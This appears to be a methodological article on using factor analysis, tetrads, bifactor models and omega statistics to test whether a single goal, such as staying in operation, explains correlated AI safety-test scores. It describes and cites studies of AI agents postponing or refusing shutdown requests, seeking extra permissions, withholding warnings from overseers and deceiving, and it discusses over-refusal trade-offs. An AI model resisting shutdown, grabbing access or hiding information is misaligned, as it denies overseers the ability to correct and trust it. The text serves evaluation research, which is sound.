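# Latent-Variable Models of Whether One Goal Explains an AI System's Test Results

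## What a battery of tests can show about a goal

Latent-variable models are statistical models that explain correlations among observed scores by unobserved quantities. The psychologist Charles Spearman laid the groundwork in 1904, when he tried to explain schoolboys' marks in different subjects by one general ability. The approach later became a standard tool of psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement, and AI researchers now apply it to language models.

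Interest in latent-variable models comes from a pattern in safety testing. When evaluators give the same AI systems a battery of different behavioral tests, the results tend to correlate. For example, a system that deceives in one test often misbehaves in others. One goal may explain all of these results, in which case the system would probably pursue that goal in situations that no evaluator has tried. But separate habits, a shared test format or a common training history can also make results correlate.

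### An example battery

Suppose evaluators test whether an AI system resists shutdown, seeks more access than a task requires, and withholds information from an overseer. They test each behavior in three formats, for a total of nine tests. Each score is the percentage of trials in which the system shows the behavior, so a higher score is always more worrying.

| | Multiple choice | Free dialogue | Simulated tool use |
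|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting shutdown | x₁: picks the option that delays shutdown | x₂: argues with an operator who wants to end the session | x₃: keeps working after a stop request |
| Seeking extra access | x₄: picks the option with wider permissions | x₅: presses the user for credentials | x₆: opens accounts or files outside the task |
| Withholding information | x₇: picks the option that omits a fault | x₈: dodges an overseer's question | x₉: leaves a warning out of a report |

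Real tests resemble several of these cells. For shutdown with tools, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, inserted a stop request partway through recorded coding sessions. The agent could stop, postpone, refuse, or first check the request's digital signature. For withholding, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, had an AI assistant choose which messages a chief executive should see, and one message recommended discontinuing the assistant. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, used multi-turn conversations in which the pressure on the system can build. They also object that multiple-choice benchmarks often test what a system knows about safety rather than how it behaves, which is a good reason to keep the three formats separate.

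The hypothesis is that one goal, to keep operating, explains all nine results.

### Goals and dispositions

A goal is an outcome that a system steers toward across situations, changing its means when the usual ones fail. A context-specific disposition is a tendency to act a certain way in a certain kind of situation, which doesn't imply that the system pursues any outcome elsewhere. For example, a person who locks the front door every night may be trying to keep burglars out or may just have a habit of locking it. If the lock breaks, a person worried about burglars would find another way to secure the door, such as wedging a chair under the handle, while a person with only the habit would not.

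A system with one goal and a system with several separate habits can get the same scores on all nine tests. Suppose the first system's goal is to stay in operation. It therefore resists shutdown, collects credentials that make it harder to stop, and keeps bad news from its overseer, who might switch it off if alarmed. The second system finishes whatever it has started, asks for any permission that might be useful, and leaves awkward facts out of its reports. Its developer may have instilled each habit separately, by rewarding completed tasks, resourcefulness and pleasant summaries. If the habits happen to affect behavior as strongly as the goal does, both systems would score, for example, 12 percent on x₃, 20 percent on x₆ and 9 percent on x₉, and match on the other six tests.

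The shutdown data show how hard it can be to tell the two accounts apart. Biyani and colleagues used a separate AI model to classify agents' non-compliant responses by the reason given. On Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, agents called the request suspicious in 39 percent of these responses and put the task first in 22 percent. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair software bugs, they appealed to nearly finished work in 14 percent and gave no justification in over half. In one case the model Kimi K3 confirmed that a shutdown request was genuine but postponed it because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted". None of the named categories concerns the agent's own survival, although 8 to 17 percent of responses fell under "other". An evaluator who saw only the rate of non-compliance could easily have concluded that the agents were trying to stay switched on.

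The stated reasons do not rule out a goal of staying in operation. Biyani and colleagues caution that the labels do not establish motivation, and an agent with that goal might well cite unfinished work. Completing the task could also be a goal in its own right, if the agent finds another route to completion when someone blocks the usual one. If so, we would expect the agent to stop without resistance once the work is done, whereas a goal of staying in operation gives no reason to expect this.

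Low scores are just as ambiguous. Järviniemi and colleagues consider a model that interferes with shutdown much less often than other models do. It may have little propensity for self-preservation, or little propensity to interfere with processes people have set up. Both explanations fit the low rate, but they predict different behavior when something unlike a shutdown procedure threatens the model's existence.

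In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model move through a grid to a target square. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the target in all 100 runs. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the agent still picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of the moves that strayed from the best route went toward the key. An evaluator who saw only the locked-door results would have taken every pickup as a step toward the target, though some probably reflected only an attraction to keys.

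### Who takes the tests

Spearman's data came from people. When the test-takers are language models, each model takes the place of one person, and psychometricians study how the models differ from each other. In *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of this field, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) use "construct" to mean a systematic pattern of responses, without claiming that the models have minds or psychological states. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so its score on a test has to be a rate or an average over many trials. Biyani and colleagues collected 3,000 responses per model in each of three settings, combining 50 tasks, six wordings of the request and ten points of interruption.

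Researchers have some freedom in choosing the "persons". Petrova and Burden tested 24 models from nine providers, and *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) tested models from 17 developers. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) instead ran its factor analysis separately within each of three models, on many variants elicited from that model. Researchers can also make several subjects out of one system by changing its system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) proposes shifting a subject along a scale from −3 to +3 in this way. These choices matter because a correlation across models from different developers can have different causes from a correlation across variants of a single model.

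### Correlations and the one-factor model

To correlate two tests, a researcher first standardizes the scores by subtracting each test's average across all test-takers and dividing by its standard deviation, so that every test has mean 0 and variance 1. The correlation r is the average product of the two standardized scores. It runs from −1 to 1, and it is positive when systems that score above average on one test tend to score above average on the other. A correlation matrix is a square table of the correlations between every pair of tests. For nine tests, it holds 36 different correlations, plus a diagonal of 1s.

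The non-compliance rates that Biyani and colleagues published for seven models can be used to calculate how strongly non-compliance on SWE-bench Verified correlates with non-compliance on Terminal-Bench 2. The correlation is 0.63 when agents can check the signature on the request. Without a signature check it is 0.26, but excluding one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, raises it to 0.68. These results cover one behavior in one format, so they would fill a single cell of the example battery.

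A latent variable is a quantity that nobody observes but that researchers infer from several observed scores. The simplest model with such a variable has just one, written η (eta):

xᵢ = λᵢη + εᵢ

Here xᵢ is a system's standardized score on test i, and η is its position on the latent variable, also with mean 0 and variance 1. If the hypothesis about the battery is right, η is the strength of the system's goal to keep operating. The loading of test i, λᵢ (lambda), measures how strongly the score depends on η. The last term, εᵢ, covers everything that affects test i alone, including chance. The model assumes that the ε terms correlate neither with η nor with one another.

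That assumption does most of the work. The correlation between tests i and j is the average of xᵢxⱼ, which is the average of (λᵢη + εᵢ)(λⱼη + εⱼ). Multiplying out gives four terms. Three of them contain an ε and average to zero, and the remaining one is λᵢλⱼ times the average of η², which is 1. So

rᵢⱼ = λᵢλⱼ

Under the model, the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings. In *The Spearman Model*, de Leeuw uses this rule to define the correlation matrices the model allows. By the same algebra, each test's variance of 1 is the sum of λᵢ² (the part due to η) and the variance of εᵢ.

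Take four tests from the battery and suppose loadings of 0.7 for x₂ (shutdown in dialogue), 0.9 for x₃ (shutdown with tools), 0.6 for x₅ (access in dialogue) and 0.8 for x₆ (access with tools). The latent variable then accounts for 81 percent of the variance in x₃ and 36 percent in x₅, and the correlations follow by multiplication:

| | x₂ | x₃ | x₅ | x₆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ | 1 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
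| x₃ | 0.63 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| x₅ | 0.42 | 0.54 | 1 | 0.48 |
| x₆ | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 1 |

Four tests can be split into two pairs in three ways, and each split gives a product of two correlations. Here all three products are equal: 0.63 × 0.48, 0.42 × 0.72 and 0.56 × 0.54 each come to 0.3024. They must be equal because each product contains all four loadings exactly once. The difference between two such products is a tetrad, and the one-factor model requires every tetrad to be zero. The rows are also proportional outside the diagonal, so the entries for x₃ are 9/7 times those for x₂ in both remaining columns. Spearman noticed something close to this in his school data, where the correlations of classics with four other subjects were 1.09 to 1.24 times those of English.

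If the two correlations within a format stay the same (0.42 for the dialogue tests, 0.72 for the tool tests) but the other four are 0.30, every correlation is still positive, so a system that does badly on one test still tends to do badly on the rest. But the three products are no longer equal (0.3024, 0.09 and 0.09), so no single latent variable can produce that matrix. Positive correlations alone are therefore much weaker evidence for one common source than they seem.

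With three tests, the one-factor model has three loadings to fit three correlations, and one can usually solve for the loadings: λ₁² = r₁₂r₁₃/r₂₃. There are no tetrads to check the result against, so a perfect fit on three tests is no evidence for one factor. The model can still fail, since correlations of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5 would give λ₁² = 1.28, which is impossible for a standardized score. With nine tests, nine loadings must reproduce 36 correlations, which leaves 27 independent constraints. Drton, Sturmfels and Sullivant (2008), in *Algebraic Factor Analysis*, give a general formula for this count and show that every equation the one-factor model imposes on the correlations follows from the tetrads.

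In a sample, no tetrad is exactly zero, even when the model is true. Drton and colleagues therefore describe a test that divides the sample tetrad by its estimated standard error and compares the result with a normal distribution. If 24 systems produced exactly the second matrix, the one with the 0.30s, the test would give about 1.4 for the tetrad 0.42 × 0.72 − 0.30 × 0.30, below the usual threshold of 1.96. That tetrad would count as evidence against one factor only with about 45 systems or more. The test is also an approximation that holds for large samples.

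### From correlated results to a goal

An evaluator who concludes from the battery that a system has the goal to keep operating relies on five premises:

1. The results on the nine tests correlate.
2. One factor fits the correlations.
3. That factor is not an artifact of the test methods or of the sample of models.
4. It is a common cause at work inside each system.
5. That cause is a goal.

Evaluators can check the correlations directly. Petrova and Burden found positive correlations between most pairs of 37 behaviors in alignment tests. The fit of one factor is a stricter requirement because the correlations must also satisfy the tetrad conditions. According to the course slides *Factor Analysis*, even a good fit does not confirm the factor model, since other models may have the same implications for the data.

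Artifacts can arise in two ways. If all nine tests use the same AI model as a judge, and that judge gives blunt answers low scores, blunt systems will score badly on every test. The 24 test-takers also supply fewer than 24 independent observations if most of them descend from a few base models.

It is harder to infer a common cause inside each system, because the correlations compare systems with one another. Suppose η is the amount of safety training that a developer gave each system, and that this training weakens three unrelated habits. The equation is the same, with negative loadings, and so is the matrix, since the product of two negative loadings is positive. Petrova and Burden concede that their own results could reflect developers who apply similar training across objectives. The factor would then be real and would predict scores, but it would describe how the systems came to differ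 rather than a common cause inside each one. Similarly, expensive houses tend to have both newer roofs and larger kitchens, although no part of the house produces both.

A cause that operates inside each system need not be a goal. The readiness to interfere with processes set up by people, which Järviniemi and colleagues contrast with self-preservation, could raise all nine scores even if the system isn't steering toward any outcome. Calling the factor "the goal to keep operating" adds the claim that the system would change its means when one is blocked. For example, an agent that couldn't disable a shutdown script would try to talk the operator out of running it. The nine scores don't record this, because each test counts one behavior in one setting, and an agent that switches means between settings gets the same scores as an agent with two habits.

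## Whether the results reduce to one factor

With four tests, a researcher can check whether one factor fits by comparing three products of correlations. The 37 behaviors that Petrova and Burden tested give 666 correlations and 66,045 sets of four, so researchers with batteries this large rely on summary statistics. These statistics can disagree. In two studies from 2026, Petrova and Burden kept one factor, while Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues kept three in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*.

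### How researchers choose the number of factors

Most methods start from the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the standardized scores that has the largest variance when the squared weights must add up to 1, and that variance is the first eigenvalue. Each later component has the largest variance among such sums that are uncorrelated with all the earlier components, and its variance is the next eigenvalue. There are as many components as tests. Each standardized test has a variance of 1, so the eigenvalues add up to the number of tests, and dividing an eigenvalue by that number gives the component's share of the total variance.

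Here are the eigenvalues of the two four-test matrices from the example battery:

| Matrix | Eigenvalues | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|
| One factor, with loadings 0.7, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8 | 2.69, 0.60, 0.45, 0.27 | 67% |
| Correlations of 0.42 and 0.72 within formats, 0.30 elsewhere | 2.19, 0.95, 0.58, 0.28 | 55% |

In the one-factor matrix, the factor accounts for 57.5 percent of the variance, which is the average of the squared loadings, while the first component accounts for 67 percent. The component accounts for more because it is a sum of observed scores, so it includes some of the variance that belongs to each test alone. A factor explains only the variance that a test shares with the other tests, called its communality.

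The choice between principal component analysis and factor analysis can change the results considerably. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) applied both methods to the scores of 60 language models on 44 capability tasks. Apart from the strongest dimension, the components and the factors matched poorly, and the two methods ranked the models differently (correlations of 0.49 to 0.73). The average factor score also agreed better with human preferences between chatbots (0.73, against 0.28 for the components). But that comparison covered only 13 models, and a plain average of the task scores did better than either method, at about 0.86.

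A common way to choose the number of factors is Kaiser's rule, which keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, since such a component accounts for more variance than a single test. Maimon and colleagues used this rule, also required the factors to explain 85 percent of the variance, and arrived at eight factors. Kaiser's rule can keep too few factors. The second matrix in the table has only one eigenvalue above 1, so the rule keeps one factor, although the tetrads show that no single factor can produce the matrix.

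Kaiser's rule also doesn't account for chance, since random data with no real correlations still produce some eigenvalues above 1, especially when there are few test-takers. Parallel analysis, which the psychologist John Horn introduced in 1965, corrects for this. The researcher generates many random data sets with the same number of test-takers and tests as the real data, computes the eigenvalues of each, and keeps a factor if its eigenvalue exceeds the 95th percentile of the random eigenvalues at the same rank. For 24 models and 37 tests, the largest eigenvalue of random data is about 5.

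Parallel analysis does not solve the problem with the second matrix. Its second eigenvalue is 0.95, while the second of four eigenvalues from random data is usually above 1, so the usual version of the method would also keep one factor. Parallel analysis shows which components stand out from noise, not whether one factor can reproduce the correlations.

Fit indices address that question. They start from a statistic, χ² (chi-squared), that grows with the gap between the observed correlations and those the model implies, and with the number of test-takers N. If the model is right, χ² is on average equal to its degrees of freedom (df), the number of correlations left over after fitting the loadings. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) expresses the excess per degree of freedom:

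RMSEA = √[(χ² − df) / (df × (N − 1))]

The comparative fit index (CFI) compares the model's excess with that of a baseline model in which no tests correlate:

CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²₀ − df₀)

The subscript 0 marks the baseline. By convention, an RMSEA below 0.06 indicates a close fit, and a CFI above 0.95 indicates an acceptable one.

### One factor among 24 models

Researchers first looked for general factors in what language models can do. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 29 models on 27 tasks. Most tasks correlated positively, with a mean correlation of 0.56, but a method that balances fit against simplicity favored three factors: comprehension, reasoning, and language modeling (the ability to predict text). Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at language modeling, which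 a single score would hide. Even the three-factor model fit poorly, with a CFI of 0.70 and an RMSEA of 0.26. A year later, Ilić and Gignac, whose study Petrova and Burden cite, reported one general factor that explained 66 percent of the variance across 591 models.

Petrova and Burden applied the same approach to alignment. They ran their 24 models through 904 scenarios on behaviors such as sycophancy, power-seeking and strategic deception. An AI judge scored each response from 1 to 5 (most desirable). After dropping 27 scenarios on which every model got the same score, they ran a principal component analysis on the models' scores for each behavior. The mean correlation between behaviors was 0.540. The first component explained 60.2 percent of the variance and the second 7.8 percent. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently a set of tests ranks the test-takers, was 0.978. Parallel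 analysis supported one factor, with a first eigenvalue of 22.28 against a threshold of 5.34.

Petrova and Burden argue that the agreement of these indicators makes the one-factor structure look robust, though they also call for replication with more models. But two of the indicators mostly restate the mean correlation. For p standardized tests with mean correlation r, alpha is

pr / (1 + (p − 1)r) = 37 × 0.54 / (1 + 36 × 0.54) = 0.977

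The size of the first component is nearly as predictable. A sum that gives all 37 behaviors equal weight has a variance of 1 + 36 × 0.54 = 20.44, and the first component's variance is at least that large. Its share of the total variance is therefore at least 55.2 percent. The remaining five points arise because some behaviors correlate with the rest more strongly than others do.

Alpha can also be high when there are several factors. Suppose 36 tests fall into two groups of 18, with correlations of 0.54 within each group and zero between them. Alpha is 0.93, even though the groups have nothing in common. The capability data of Burnell and colleagues are another example, this time from real models. By the formulas above, the mean correlation of 0.56 implies an alpha of about 0.97 and a first component that explains at least 57 percent of the variance, much like the alignment data, yet Burnell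 and colleagues still preferred three factors. Estimating how much of a total score comes from a general factor requires another statistic, omega-hierarchical.

In the parallel analysis, an eigenvalue of 22.28 could hardly come from noise, so these 24 models clearly differ along some broad dimension of behavior. It is much less clear that there are no smaller factors.

### Where self-preservation falls

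If the general factor were a goal to keep operating, shutdown tests should be among the tests that depend on it most. In Petrova and Burden's data, self-preservation was the only one of the 37 behaviors with a negative loading, at −0.113. The other two behaviors in the example battery have close counterparts in their list, power-seeking and lying by omission, which both loaded well, at 0.737 and 0.689. Strategic deception and misrepresenting the model's own capabilities had the highest loadings, both at 0.963.

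Petrova and Burden interpret the negative loading to mean that models with high general scores show less self-preserving behavior, but their scoring rules imply the opposite. A high self-preservation score means a model responded appropriately to shutdown or modification. In their published example, a user asks whether the model would want its kill switch removed, and a model that clearly supports keeping the switch gets a 5. A negative loading would therefore mean that models with better scores elsewhere were slightly less accepting of shutdown.

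Self-preservation's loading of −0.113 is too close to zero to give either interpretation much support. A loading on a principal component is the correlation between a test and the component, and with 24 models, a correlation of −0.113 has a 95 percent confidence interval of about −0.49 to 0.30. Self-preservation's strongest negative correlation with any other behavior was −0.26, but a correlation across 24 models has to reach about 0.40 in either direction to be statistically significant. So there isn't good evidence that self-preservation works against alignment in general.

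A near-zero loading is still informative. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, which analyzed variants of single models, also found one. Power-seeking loaded at 0.81 and acquiring resources at 0.51 on one factor, together with narcissism and sycophancy. Self-preservation had no loading stronger than −0.07 on any of the three factors, averaged over the three base models. The self-preservation score did vary, since training a model to claim sentience raised it by 1.10 on the study's standardized scale, more than any other benign training raised a harmful trait.

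Both results count against the hypothesis that a goal to keep operating explains a model's behavior across the whole battery. They count less against the existence of such a goal, because the tests may measure it badly. A model can say it supports its kill switch and still work around a stop request during a task. Petrova and Burden's scenarios also include simulated tools, but their example for self-preservation is a question about the model's opinion.

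### How much of the factor is capability

A broad factor could also reflect how capable the models are. More capable models may be better at working out what a scenario calls for, and developers who can afford to train them may also spend more on safety training. Petrova and Burden checked this by comparing each model's score on the general factor with its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many capability benchmarks. The correlation was 0.72 across the 19 models that had both scores. They cite Ren and colleagues (2024), who found a similar overlap between capability and many safety benchmarks.

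The correlation of 0.72 means that capability is associated with about half of the variance in factor scores (0.72² ≈ 0.52). The first component explains about 60 percent of the variance in a typical behavior, so if capability acts only through the general factor, it accounts for about 31 percent (0.52 × 0.60) of the variance in that behavior.

We can use the same assumption to estimate how strongly two behaviors would correlate among equally capable models. Take two behaviors that correlate at 0.6 because each has a loading of √0.6, or 0.775:

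1. Each behavior correlates with capability at 0.775 × 0.72 = 0.558.
2. Capability therefore contributes 0.558² = 0.311 to the correlation between them, which leaves 0.289.
3. Holding capability constant also reduces the variance of each behavior, from 1 to 1 − 0.311 = 0.689.
4. The remaining correlation is 0.289 / 0.689 = 0.42.

Holding capability constant would weaken the typical correlation but not remove it. The estimate is rough because it comes from only 19 models. The 95 percent confidence interval for 0.72 is about 0.39 to 0.88, so the remaining correlation could be anywhere from 0.56 down to 0.25. The remaining correlation would also differ if capability affected some behaviors directly, for example by helping a model notice a hidden instruction in a document.

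More capable models in this sample behaved better, as measured by the general factor, whatever explains the remaining correlation. These scores contain no sign that the more capable systems pursue goals of their own, but a system that hid such a goal well would also score highly.

### Three factors in eight benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected responses from 192 models to eight existing safety benchmarks, which contain 5,255 prompts in total. Five benchmarks test whether a model refuses harmful requests. OR-Bench-Hard tests over-refusal, the tendency to refuse harmless requests that look harmful, so a model scores well by answering. Health-ORSC covers harm that depends on context, and TruthfulQA measures truthfulness. For each benchmark, the researchers estimated every model's standing with a two-parameter item model, which gives more weight to prompts that separate models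 well. They then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models that had a valid score for every prompt they kept.

One factor explained 47 percent of the variance and fitted badly, with an RMSEA of 0.32. A one-factor model of eight tests has 20 degrees of freedom, so this RMSEA corresponds to a χ² of roughly 290, compared with about 20 for a correct model. Two factors explained 69 percent, but their CFI of 0.88 was still too low. Three factors explained 77 percent and reached a CFI of 0.97.

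Fonseca Rivera and colleagues named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Refusal strictness correlated at 0.65 with contextual harm but only 0.01 with truthfulness. Over-refusal scores loaded in the opposite direction from refusal scores. Models that did well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two tests of refusing harmful requests, tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests over-refusal, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. A developer could therefore raise a model's average safety score by making it refuse more requests of every kind.

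One factor can account for the trade-off between refusal and over-refusal, because a one-factor model allows negative loadings. A single latent variable for strictness can raise refusal scores while lowering scores on OR-Bench-Hard. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted a one-dimensional model directly to the individual prompts, HarmBench loaded at 0.92 and OR-Bench-Hard at −0.64. The trade-off breaks the positive manifold, but a second factor is needed mainly because truthfulness varies almost independently of strictness.

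The evidence for three factors over two is weaker. RMSEA improved with every added factor but never reached the conventional standard. The model fitted to individual prompts predicted the responses of unseen AI models much better with two dimensions than with one, and somewhat better with three than with two. However, BIC, which penalizes extra parameters more heavily, was best with two. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues conclude only that there are at least two factors.

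### Why the answers differ

| Study | Test-takers and tests | Scoring | Method | Factors kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 models, 27 capability tasks | The benchmark's own metrics | Factor analysis | 3 |
| Petrova and Burden | 24 models, 37 behaviors | One AI judge | Principal components | 1 |
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | 134 models, 8 benchmarks | A prescribed judge per benchmark | Factor analysis | 3 |

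The studies used different tests, which probably explains much of their disagreement. Burnell and colleagues point out that the results of any factor analysis depend on the tasks in it. Petrova and Burden wrote their scenarios for one project, and their top score requires a response that is both appropriate and helpful. A model therefore loses points on the same scale whether it refuses too much or too little, so the trade-off between the two cannot show up as a correlation between tests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues combined benchmarks from different research groups, including one that rewards the opposite of strictness. The mean correlation among their eight benchmarks was only 0.10, which gives an alpha of about 0.47 instead of 0.977.

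A narrow battery, however, can easily produce one factor. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) analyzed refusals on MultiJail, a set of harmful requests on various topics. The first eigenvalue was 7.37 times the second, close to the ratio of 7.7 in Petrova and Burden's data. The paper concludes from this that models refuse different kinds of harm through a shared mechanism. That may be right, but a battery that tests only refusal would be expected to give one strong factor. A dominant first eigenvalue therefore reveals little about the range of behavior that a factor covers.

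Scoring may also have pushed the two safety studies in opposite directions. Petrova and Burden used one judge for all 37 behaviors, so any habit of that judge would add to every correlation. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used the judge that each benchmark prescribed, and their three factors line up with three types of judge. All four benchmarks on the refusal factor use a large language model as judge. The two on the contextual-harm factor, AdvBench and Health-ORSC, are the only ones that rely on string matching. The two on the truthfulness factor use a classifier and a text-similarity model. The factors may still reflect real differences in behavior, since AdvBench and Health-ORSC could correlate for other reasons, but nobody can separate what the benchmarks test from how they are scored with these data. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also caution that their factor names only summarize the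 loadings.

The extraction method matters less. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also tried parallel analysis based on principal components, and it kept two factors instead of three. Petrova and Burden's method would therefore still have rejected a single factor on the eight benchmarks. The usual fit indices can't be used for the reverse comparison, because 24 models are too few for a standard maximum-likelihood factor analysis of 37 behaviors.

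The number of test-takers has a larger effect. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, the test-takers were variants of three base models. With 73 to 89 variants of each, parallel analysis supported three factors for two base models and four for the third. With only the 14 to 18 variants per base model that were fine-tuned toward a trait, it supported one or two. The narrower set of variants may explain part of the drop, but parallel analysis is also worse at detecting smaller factors when there are few test-takers, because noise produces larger eigenvalues.

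Smaller factors were nearly impossible to find in Petrova and Burden's study. Parallel analysis keeps a second factor only if its eigenvalue exceeds the 95th percentile for random data, which is somewhat above 4 for 24 rows and 37 columns. According to the published loadings, the first component leaves 3.7 units of variance in the eight honesty behaviors. Even if a separate honesty factor accounted for all of it, its eigenvalue would be below the threshold, and parallel analysis would still keep one factor. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, with 134 models and eight benchmarks, needed a second eigenvalue of only about 1.4. Two benchmarks that correlate at 0.52 with each other and with nothing else would produce an eigenvalue of 1.52.

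## Bifactor models and omega-hierarchical

A battery can have one source that affects every test and smaller sources that each affect only a few. Counting factors misses this structure because it forces a choice between one factor and several. The bifactor model, which Karl Holzinger and Frances Swineford introduced in 1937, includes both kinds of source. It also gives an estimate of how much of a total score comes from the general source, which Cronbach's alpha can't provide.

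### General and group factors

In a bifactor model, every test loads on a general factor and on one group factor, which it shares only with similar tests:

xᵢ = λᵢg + κᵢsₖ + εᵢ

Here g is the general factor, sₖ is the group factor for behavior k, and κᵢ (kappa) is test i's loading on that group factor. All factors have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated. Multiplying out as in the one-factor model gives a correlation of λᵢλⱼ between two tests of different behaviors and λᵢλⱼ + κᵢκⱼ between two tests of the same behavior.

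Suppose each of the nine tests in the example battery loads 0.6 on the general factor and 0.5 on the group factor for its behavior. Tests of different behaviors then correlate at 0.36 and tests of the same behavior at 0.61. The general factor accounts for 36 percent of the variance in each test and the group factor for 25 percent. The remaining 39 percent is unique to the test.

If the hypothesis about the battery is right, g is the goal to keep operating, and the group factors cover whatever is specific to one behavior, such as a habit of finishing tasks that raises only the shutdown scores. A one-factor model can't reproduce these correlations. Two shutdown tests and two access tests can be split into pairs in three ways, and a one-factor model requires the product of the two pairs' correlations to be the same each time. Here the product is 0.61 × 0.61 = 0.37 when tests of the same behavior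 are paired, and 0.36 × 0.36 = 0.13 for the other two splits.

To estimate the loadings, Qiao, Chen and Ying (2025), in *Exploratory Hierarchical Factor Analysis with an Application to Psychological Measurement*, require at least three tests for every factor, and at least seven for a general factor with group factors below it. The example battery just meets the first requirement.

### The higher-order model

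In a higher-order model, the general factor affects the tests only indirectly. Each behavior has its own factor fₖ, each test loads on the factor for its behavior, and the behavior factors load on g:

xᵢ = βᵢfₖ + εᵢ and fₖ = γₖg + δₖ

The term δₖ is the part of the behavior factor that g doesn't explain. In this battery, the goal would strengthen a general tendency to resist shutdown, which would then raise all three shutdown scores.

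The Schmid-Leiman transformation, published in 1957, turns a higher-order model into a bifactor model by substituting the second equation into the first. A test's general loading is then βᵢγₖ, and its group loading is βᵢ√(1 − γₖ²). With β = 0.781 and γ = 0.768, the general loading is 0.6 and the group loading is 0.5, as in the example battery.

Within one behavior, all the general loadings contain the same γₖ, so the ratio of general to group loading must be the same for every test (here 1.2). An ordinary bifactor model has no such restriction. The restriction would be wrong if, for example, continuing to work after a stop request (x₃) depended mostly on the goal, while the multiple-choice answers (x₁) depended mostly on how a system talks about shutdown. Qiao and colleagues consider the transformation flawed because of this restriction and cite a case in which it failed to recover a true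 bifactor structure.

Researchers still use the bifactor model. *Measurement Invariance in Longitudinal Bifactor Models* describes applying it to 106 questionnaire items on depression, anxiety, antisocial behavior and other problems. Models with separate but correlated factors had produced correlations above 0.85 between factors, which suggested that a general factor accounted for them.

With only three behaviors, evaluators can't use a higher-order model to test for a general factor, for the same reason that a perfect fit on three tests is no evidence for one factor. A model in which the three dispositions are merely correlated, perhaps because developers train against all of them together, would fit equally well. Evaluators would need at least four behaviors to test whether the dispositions have a common source.

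### Omega and explained common variance

Three statistics summarize a bifactor model. Omega-total (ωₜ) is the share of variance in the total score that comes from all the factors together, and omega-hierarchical (ωₕ) is the share that comes from the general factor:

ωₜ = [(Σλᵢ)² + Σₖ(Σκᵢ)²] / Var(total)

ωₕ = (Σλᵢ)² / Var(total)

The inner sum Σκᵢ runs over the tests of one behavior. Explained common variance (ECV) ignores the total score and compares the squared loadings:

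ECV = Σλᵢ² / (Σλᵢ² + Σκᵢ²)

For the example battery:

1. The general loadings add up to 9 × 0.6 = 5.4, so the general factor contributes 5.4² = 29.16 to the variance of the total score.
2. The group loadings add up to 1.5 for each behavior, so the three group factors contribute 3 × 1.5² = 6.75.
3. The parts that belong to single tests contribute 9 × 0.39 = 3.51.
4. The total variance is 29.16 + 6.75 + 3.51 = 39.42.
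5. Omega-hierarchical is 29.16 / 39.42 = 0.74, and omega-total is 35.91 / 39.42 = 0.91.
6. Explained common variance is 3.24 / (3.24 + 2.25) = 0.59.

An omega-hierarchical of 0.74 means that the total score correlates with the general factor at √0.74 = 0.86, so ranking systems by total score would roughly rank them by the general factor. The factor still explains only 36 percent of the variance in each test.

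Omega-total is the share of variance in the total score that is neither noise nor specific to one test. It provides almost no evidence about a goal, because it can be high when no general factor exists. Explained common variance is more informative here, and it shows that 41 percent of the variance the tests share is specific to one behavior. Even if the general factor were a goal, separate dispositions would matter nearly as much for how a system behaves in a given kind of test.

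The table shows how the three statistics change when the battery does:

| Battery | ωₕ | ωₜ | ECV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine tests, general loadings 0.6, group loadings 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.59 |
| Nine tests, no general factor, group loadings 0.78 | 0 | 0.82 | 0 |
| Thirty tests of ten behaviors, loadings 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.59 |

The third battery has the same loadings as the first, so no test depends more on the general factor than it did in the first. Omega-hierarchical rises because the influences of ten separate behaviors partly cancel out in the total, while the general factor adds up across all thirty tests. A battery as large as the one Petrova and Burden used can have a high omega-hierarchical even if the general factor is modest.

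### The same 0.74 without a goal

Suppose the systems have no goal in common, and g is instead bluntness, which a shared AI judge penalizes on all nine tests. If every test again loads 0.6 on g, the calculation is the same, so omega-hierarchical is still 0.74, omega-total 0.91 and explained common variance 0.59.

The general factor can also be a mixture of a goal and another trait, such as bluntness. If every test loads 0.4 on the goal and 0.447 on bluntness, the squared loadings add up to 0.16 + 0.20 = 0.36, and the correlations don't change. Fitting a bifactor model would again give one general factor with loadings of 0.6. But the goal would account for only (9 × 0.4)² / 39.42 = 33 percent of the variance in the total score, not 74 percent.

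The three statistics therefore measure how strong a general factor is but do not show what it is. If an evaluator already had good reason to believe that the factor was a goal, the statistics would help estimate what the goal affects. For example, if a test of a fourth behavior had a general loading of 0.6, the total score on the nine existing tests would correlate with it at 0.6 × 5.4 / √39.42 = 0.52. The total score would then predict about 27 percent of the variance in scores from a kind of situation that the nine tests did not cover.

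### Omega in language models

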